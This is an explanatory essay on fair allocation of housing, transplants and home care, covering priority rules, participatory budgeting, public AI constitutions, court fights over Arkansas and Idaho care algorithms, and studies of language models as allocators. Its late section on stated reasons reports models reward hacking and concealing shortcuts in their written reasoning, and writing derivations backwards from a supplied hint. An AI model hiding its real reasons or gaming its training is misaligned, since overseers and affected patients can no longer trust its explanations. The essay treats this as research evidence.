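In an invented example, 100 people need housing: 20 urgently, 30 moderately and 50 mildly. Group X has 40 members, 15 with urgent need, 15 with moderate need and 10 with mild need. Group Y has 60 members, 5 with urgent need, 15 with moderate need and 40 with mild need. The weighted rule reserves 40 per cent of places for urgent need, 35 per cent for moderate need and 25 per cent for mild need.

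| Places | Rule | Group X housed | Group Y housed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Strict order | 62.5% | 25.0% | 2.5 |
| 40 | Weighted shares | 52.5% | 31.7% | 1.7 |
| 10 | Strict order | 18.8% | 4.2% | 4.5 |
| 10 | Weighted shares | 13.1% | 7.9% | 1.7 |

As places run short, the ratio between the groups' chances of getting a place grows under the strict order and stays the same under weighted shares. If nobody in group Y were urgent, a strict order with 10 places would give the group none. Moon and Guha prove that this ratio can become arbitrarily large. But the gap in percentage points shrinks under the strict order, from 37.5 to 14.6, so an agency could report that inequality had fallen even though group Y's chances had dropped sharply relative to everyone else's.

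The gap isn't necessarily unfair, because Group X has more urgent cases and priorities are meant to help those first. With 40 places, the weighted rule leaves four urgent people without housing while it houses ten with mild needs. A strict order is easier to defend when the categories measure need accurately, and much harder when they rest on guesses like those of Oregon's clinical panels. The people who set the weights in the lung exercise compared factors but were not asked to choose between a strict order and a weighted rule.

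### Receipts for voters

A Swiss arts fund has used a version of guaranteed shares in which the people deciding hold the shares. Each year a foundation in Winterthur invites about forty residents, chosen by lottery, to give away roughly 400,000 Swiss francs. In the 2025 round, 38 residents considered 121 proposals and gave 378,901 francs to 43 of them (Yang and Scheurer, 2025, *Komitee Equal Shares*).

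The calculation builds on the Method of Equal Shares, which gives each voter an equal share of the budget as virtual money. A project can win only if its supporters can pay for it together, and the rule first buys the project that costs its supporters least relative to how much they value it. Suppose ten voters have 10,000 francs, or 1,000 each. Six want a festival that costs 6,000 and a concert that costs 4,000, and they value the two equally. The other four want a workshop that costs 3,000.

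Counting votes would fund the festival and the concert and leave the other four voters with nothing. Under Equal Shares, the six supporters of the concert buy it first, paying 667 francs each. That leaves them with 2,000 francs in total, too little for the festival. The other four then buy the workshop, paying 750 francs each. The remaining 3,000 francs go unspent, a known weakness that later versions of the method are designed to reduce.

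The Winterthur residents also agreed on eight aims for the money, weighted them online, and assessed proposals in small groups, with each group looking at one aim. Both the individuals and the groups had virtual money to spend. This process separated what residents would enjoy themselves from what they thought would be good for the city. Oregon mixed the two when it used people's ratings of their own imagined health to set priorities for everyone.

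Each funded project comes with a receipt that lists how much of its cost came from individual voters and how much from each group. Residents could inspect the results on the day of the decision. Oregon's hand adjustments left no such record. However, a receipt shows who supported a project, but not whether they had good reasons. The method also works better for distributing a fund among many projects than for allocating a single pair of lungs, which can't be divided.

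### Public principles for a language model

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. Anthropic already trained its Claude models with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. The experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI*, replaced the company's list with one from the public.

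Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people write short statements and vote on one another's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The tool sorted voters into two groups by their voting patterns, and the researchers kept statements that both groups supported. They removed duplicates and rewrote the rest in the form needed for training. About half of the resulting ideas overlapped with Anthropic's constitution. The public's list placed more emphasis on impartiality and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities.

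Selecting statements for agreement keeps a majority from overruling a minority, but it also leaves out statements people dispute. One statement put the common good ahead of individual liberty and another did the reverse, and neither was selected. Oregon's thirteen values had the same weakness.

The researchers trained one small model on each list. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics and had similar political leanings, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine measures of social stereotyping. None of these tests directly measured how closely a model followed the principles it was trained on. OTA could compare Oregon's computed order with its published one line by line, but there is no equally simple way to compare a model's answers to millions of questions with a principle such as "be accessible to people with disabilities".

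Anthropic kept control over which of the experiment's results to use. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added a disability rights principle from the experiment to its constitution. In this case, public consultation added a protection for disabled people, thirty-two years after HHS rejected Oregon's list for undervaluing them.

In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to difficult requests, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI changed some passages and published its reasons for leaving others unchanged. This process is closer to the lung committee's practice than to Oregon's, although a company that consults the public about its own product can ignore the answers more easily than a body legally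 required to consult.

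## Can an automated allocator be challenged, and can it give its true reasons?

People waiting for a lung transplant in the United States can look up the formula that ranks them. Arkansas and Idaho cut disabled people's home care using formulas the states had not properly explained, and the people affected had to go to court to challenge the cuts.

### Arkansas: hours of care by algorithm

Before 2016, nurses in Arkansas assessed disabled people on Medicaid and decided how many hours of paid home help they needed with tasks such as dressing and bathing. The state then began using an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups to make the decision instead. It sorted people into groups by how much care similar people tend to use, and the group determined the hours.

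Arkansas reduced care for Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who has Alzheimer's disease, according to an order by the federal judge D. P. Marshall. In a state lawsuit, people with severe physical disabilities said the change had cut their hours of care by 43 per cent on average and left them with too little. The state Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their favour in 2017, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*.

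Judge Wendell Griffen ruled against the state on 14 May 2018, but his objection was to how it had adopted the algorithm. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, he found that the public notice had not mentioned the specific nature and significance of the change. He barred the department from using the algorithm for anyone until it adopted a proper rule.

The victory was brief. The department proposed an emergency rule, and a legislative committee approved it the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Griffen then held the department in contempt, as Davis reported in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*. In 2019 the state Supreme Court overturned that finding 5-2. It held that the emergency rule met Griffen's demand for proper adoption, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

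The state also could not go back to letting nurses set the hours. In an email quoted by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, a CMS official told Arkansas that the agency "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". CMS had a reasonable concern, because two nurses can give the same person different hours. But an algorithm can also give everyone with the same condition the same wrong number of hours, and Griffen's ruling on public notice did not decide whether the hours were right for anybody.

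Arkansas later brought in another assessment tool, and the lawsuits continued. One woman had received home care and delivered meals since 2015. After an assessment in January 2019, the state told her in March that her care would end. It ended ten days later, on the day the state received her letter of appeal, according to the radio station KHOZ. The plaintiffs argued that federal rules required the state to continue benefits during an appeal. If benefits stop, someone who needs help to wash and eat could go three months without it before winning an appeal, and winning would not make up for the missed care.

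In 2023 the department agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a suit by three disabled people over cuts to their care. It also promised changes to prevent improper cuts in the programme, which by then served about 11,000 people, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

### Idaho: a budget without an explanation

Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for care outside institutions. A software program called the Budget Tool calculated the amount from an assessment of each person's needs. A person's services could not cost more than their budget unless they won an appeal.

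In July 2011 the state changed the tool's weights, variables and constant, and many budgets fell. The notices gave the new amount without saying why it was lower, according to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage (2015). The plaintiffs' complaint, which Courthouse News reproduces, describes cuts of up to 42 per cent. The ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represented the plaintiffs, says the state called the formula a trade secret when people asked how it had reached these figures.

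An invented budget shows what such a notice leaves out. Suppose the formula is a constant plus a weight multiplied by a needs score.

| | Constant | Weight | Needs score | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old formula, last year's assessment | $10,000 | $500 | 40 | $30,000 |
| New formula, this year's assessment | $8,000 | $450 | 38 | $25,100 |

The budget falls by $4,900. If we make the changes one at a time from left to right, the lower constant removes $2,000, the lower weight another $2,000, and the lower needs score $900. A participant who thinks the assessor made a mistake can dispute the $900 with medical evidence. The other $4,000 comes from the state's decision to change the formula, so medical evidence can't restore it. A participant who sees only the new budget of $25,100 can't tell whether to dispute the assessment or the formula.

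Judge B. Lynn Winmill repeatedly ruled against the state. One notice said that several factors might have affected a budget. He ruled that it violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure, because it failed to explain "which combination of factors actually affected each participant's budget". ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance* quotes the passage. A court also ordered the state to publish its formulas, and a federal appeals court upheld that order in 2015.

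In March 2016 Winmill struck down the formula. He also ordered substantial new safeguards for participants, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Department of Health and Welfare* (2016). His *Memorandum Decision & Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016) notes that moving disabled people out of institutions can save money as well as improve their care. A budget too small to keep someone at home may therefore cost the state more in the end.

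The settlement that followed, described in National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*, lets participants copy the booklet in which the assessor scored them and requires budget notices to explain changes more clearly. The state also agreed to write down what a person must show to get a larger budget for health and safety reasons. Carrying out the settlement has been slow. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an official who helps supervise a case, to speed it up, according to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

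| | Arkansas | Idaho |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell the public about the nature and significance of a new method before adopting it | Tell each participant why their own budget changed |
| Explanation | The 2018 ruling dealt only with public notice | Publish the formula and identify the factors that affected this person |
| Appeal | The 2023 settlement promised measures against improper cuts | The 2016 settlement promised help with appeals and a written standard for exceptions |

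Idaho's requirements are much more useful than Arkansas's to someone who has lost care, because Idaho had to show people their own numbers, which they need to find a mistake. Arkansas satisfied its Supreme Court by adopting the algorithm again with the required paperwork.

### A federal rule on decision tools

Since 2024, a federal regulation has forbidden the health programmes it covers to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". Its wording is general enough to cover both old formulas and new models. The regulation also requires institutions to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* reproduces the text as it stood in February 2026.

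Whether the regulation applies depends little on the technology. *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says it covers paper flowcharts as well as software, and includes tools that help decide eligibility or medical necessity.

The duty to look for risky inputs suits a points formula, which has a short list of inputs, better than a language model, which takes in whatever is in the patient's notes. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhang in which indirect clues in emergency patients' notes triggered bias even after explicit identity details were removed. These duties also don't require anyone to tell a patient why a tool led to a refusal.

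### Four things people mean by "giving reasons"

An agency that says its system "gives reasons" may be offering any of these:

- Showing the rule means publishing what the system counts and how much.
- Showing the derivation means working through the rule for one person, so that they can see how it gave this result.
- Justifying the rule means arguing that it counts the right things in the right amounts.
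- Giving a persuasive account means writing, once the decision exists, an explanation that a reader finds convincing.

A points formula does the first two exactly. Idaho's could have done so from the start if the state had not kept it secret. The formula doesn't include the reasons for its point values, so officials have to explain why living alone is worth 20 points and not 10.

A language model can produce a persuasive explanation for almost any decision, including a bad one. If the model made the decision itself, there may be no rule to publish apart from its instructions, and a patient can't learn from "consider need and fairness" how the model weighed one against the other. The model's explanation may be true, but someone has to test it because it would be just as persuasive if it were false.

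### Do models choose as people do?

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave language models some of the cases that people had already judged in the kidney exchange study, using its eight patient profiles, which differ in age, drinking and health. The models agreed with people on the top two and bottom two profiles but were more rigid about those in between. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of everything else, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. People usually favoured the younger patient, but heavy drinking and past cancer together could outweigh youth.

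The models also gave nearly the same answer every time. In a set of 14 cases, 17 per cent of people's answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.2 and 6 per cent of each model's answers. Dickerson and colleagues worry that this consistency hides reasonable disagreement. Their concern is fair for a model that advises a committee but weaker for one that allocates, because patients with the same facts should get the same result, as they always do under a points formula.

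Training on human decisions made the models' decisions more like people's. The researchers took 40 decisions from each of 132 people, trained models on the first 30 and tested them on the last 10. For comparison, they trained a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of simple questions about the patients.

| Correct predictions | Choose one patient | Coin flip also allowed |
|---|---|---|
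| Qwen-3-14B before training | 58.0% | 45.2% |
| Qwen-3-14B after training | 76.7% | 65.8% |
| Decision tree | 77.6% | 64.4% |

The best of the four language models did about as well as the decision tree, perhaps because three facts about each patient left little for a language model to add. But many allocation rules use only a few facts, and an agency can print a small decision tree and send it to a patient.

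Newer models are also less likely than people to favour a patient with no history of heavy drinking, drug use or smoking. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. In each case two patients needed one kidney, and one of them had such a history. The patient without that history was chosen by 67.6 per cent of people. Models with extended reasoning chose that patient 9.4 per cent of the time, and models without it 24.7 per cent. Most models chose at random.

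The models rated patients as responsible for their behaviour to the same degree as people did, but they rated allocating a kidney on that basis as more unfair, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale compared with people's 3.9. This seems to conflict with the earlier study, in which models rarely chose to flip a coin. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference to their cases, in which the patients were otherwise identical and the behaviour had no further medical effect.

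The models were not obviously wrong. HHS objected in 1992 when Oregon refused liver transplants because of drinking, so the models' answers on this question may be closer to American disability law than most respondents' answers were. But an agency that claims to follow public values should not use a model that replaces those values without the public's knowledge. If the law forbids acting on a popular preference, the agency should say so in the rule, where people can argue about it.

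### Do they give the same answer twice?

Rewording the random option as "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance" did not change the pattern that Hosseini and colleagues found. Replacing "responsible" with "at fault" mattered more. People treated the two terms alike, but models that had accepted that patients were responsible were much less willing than people to say that a patient was at fault for missing out on a kidney.

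A change in procedure can also matter. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) asked four models how strongly they would recommend each of two patients for earlier treatment. Treatment had an 85 per cent chance of success for one patient and 82.5 per cent for the other. Success was worth about 20 QALYs to either, so the expected difference was half a QALY. The researchers then asked again with an added sentence about the patients' backgrounds, such as which of them came from a poorer family or cared for a relative. They did this both with and without showing the model its earlier answer.

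Four models and eight kinds of background gave 32 comparisons. In 16 of them, the effect of the added sentence differed significantly depending on whether the model could see its earlier answer. Seeing that answer usually moved the model further towards the patient with the lower chance of success, but in five comparisons it had the opposite effect.

An appeal is much like this experiment, because a patient adds a fact to a case that the system has already decided. An agency that sends appeals to a model would have to choose whether to show it the first decision, and this seemingly technical choice could change who gets treated.

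Ranking many people causes further trouble. A model may say that Ann needs housing more than Bob, Bob more than Cy, and Cy more than Ann. Whatever order the agency then gives them, it has to ignore one of those answers. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measured how often this happens with a long-established statistic,

ζ = 1 − T / Tmax,

where T is the number of such circles among all groups of three, and Tmax is the largest number possible. A score of 1 means there are no circles.

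Suppose a model compares five applicants in pairs, and they win 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons. Five people make ten groups of three. In a group without a circle, one member beats the other two. Each applicant with three wins does this in three groups, the applicant with two wins does it in one, and those with one win never do, so 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 7 groups have no circle. The other three groups are circles. Five people can form at most five circles, so ζ = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

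A model with no circles in its choices can still be unreliable. One that shuffled the applicants at random each morning and kept to that order all day would have no circles, but its ranking would change the next day. Pokharel and colleagues therefore also compared rankings from separate runs. On real data about homeless households and emergency patients, Llama had the fewest circles and Qwen gave the most stable rankings. A person's place can depend on how a program happened to resolve the model's contradictions, which is not a defensible reason to make a family wait.

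These tests cannot detect a model that is unfair in the same way every time. Researchers look for this kind of bias by changing only one detail of a case. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a study by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each. The models' recommendations varied with race, housing, income and other details without medical justification. Splitting the work among several models might help if one of them checks the others. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) sets up a test of this idea by comparing one model that does everything with a team of nine in a simulated disaster.

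### Do the stated reasons match the real ones?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and it is tempting to treat this "chain of thought" as a record of how they decided. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out what it would take for that to be true:

- The written steps matter. If a step could say the opposite without changing the answer, it was not a reason for it.
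- The answer depends on the steps, and not on something else that the steps merely dress up.
- The account leaves out nothing important.
- The reasoning is sound by the standards of the task, such as logic or law. The paper treats this as less strict, since a model can honestly report a bad argument.

Models often fail these tests. In one experiment, researchers included an answer in the question and looked at cases where the model used it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations mentioned the supplied answer about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39 per cent. In another, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a step-by-step derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had started from the hint and worked backwards. A refusal letter written this way would look sound without giving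 the real reason for the refusal.

These are older models, and tests with hints may exaggerate the problem, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies which found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer, as in a long calculation where it has to write down intermediate results.

That is less reassuring for allocation, because choosing between two short patient profiles takes no long calculation, so a model can probably settle on a patient at once and write the argument afterwards. Hosseini and colleagues relied partly on this kind of text when they found that most models accepted the patient's responsibility and then set it aside for the sake of fairness. They got better evidence by changing the facts. When the patient could not have known the health risks, models without extended reasoning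 favoured the other patient 12.6 per cent of the time, down from 37.4 per cent when the patient did know. This shows that the patient's knowledge affected the choice, whatever the models wrote about it.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a method for finding reasons that a model does not state. The method changes a detail in job, loan and university applications, and flags the detail if the model's decisions change significantly but its written reasons do not mention it. It found such details in hiring, for example. An applicant could not have discovered them from one rejection letter, because the pattern shows only across many applications.

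Training can widen the gap between a model's stated reasons and its true ones. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) argues that models rewarded for giving good and safe reasons learn to give reasons people find acceptable, which may differ from what happened inside them. Google has measured an effect of this sort. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) to the model's written reasoning.

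*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Over the training run, words about shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of them, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. In a similar run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

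This was one small run that Google did not use for any product, and it concerned cheating on tasks, not choosing between patients. But the lesson seems likely to apply to allocation too. If an agency penalised a model for mentioning a patient's drinking, the model might soon stop mentioning it in its explanations but still make the same decisions.

### One case, two designs

Suppose a county has one home-care place left and two applicants, Rosa and Karl. Its published rule gives an applicant 4 points for each daily task they need help with, 20 for living alone, and 15 for a hospital stay in the past six months. Rosa's file lists her as living with her daughter, but the daughter has moved out.

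| | Rosa, from her file | Rosa, corrected | Karl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks needing help | 8 × 4 = 32 | 8 × 4 = 32 | 6 × 4 = 24 |
| Lives alone | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Recent hospital stay | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 47 | 67 | 59 |

In the first design, a language model reads both files and decides. It chooses Karl and writes Rosa a considerate letter saying that his need is greater because he has nobody at home. That may be why it chose him. Rosa can write back about her daughter, but she cannot know whether this will make any difference. If the model reverses its decision, she won't know whether the correction or the complaint itself changed the result.

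The county could find out more by running the case a hundred times with the daughter at home and a hundred times without her. If the model chose Karl 80 times in the first set and 45 in the second, the daughter evidently mattered. Being able to run this test is an advantage over human officials, who may also misjudge their own reasons and can't decide the same case two hundred times without remembering their earlier decisions. But Rosa can't run the test herself, and it wouldn't give her a rule to hold the county to.

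In the second design, the model picks the relevant facts out of the files, an ordinary program adds up the points, and the model turns the result into a readable letter. Rosa learns from the letter that she was 12 points behind and that the county recorded her as living with someone. She sends proof that her daughter has left, the program adds 20 points, and she gets the place. Anyone can check the letter against the calculation, so a convincing but wrong explanation is easier to catch.

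The model can still do harm in this design. It might misread a note about bathing, or be more likely to record a need for help for some kinds of patients than for others. But these errors would appear in a short list of facts that Rosa can read and correct, much as participants in Idaho can now check their assessor's booklet.

Karl's case is the best argument for letting the model decide. A neighbour gives him his insulin and cooks for him, but she is moving away next week, and the rule gives no points for that. A model that reads the whole file might rate his danger as higher than Rosa's because of it, whereas the program will always rank him second. Oregon's broad condition-treatment pairs failed some patients in the same way. No list of factors will cover everyone, and a longer list is harder to understand.

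But a model that can take the neighbour into account can also be influenced by Karl's race or income, and its letter may not mention either. So the second design seems better when a few facts capture most of what matters, provided that it allows exceptions for people like Karl. The model could flag something in his file that the rule doesn't cover, and a named official could then decide whether to make an exception and write down why. Idaho's settlement promised a written standard for cases of this kind. Exceptions bring back some discretion, and people with good advocates will probably get more of them, so the county should publish how many it grants and on what grounds. If officials keep granting them to people whose carers have left, the county can add the loss of a carer to the rule, and the next person in Karl's position will get the points without having to ask.
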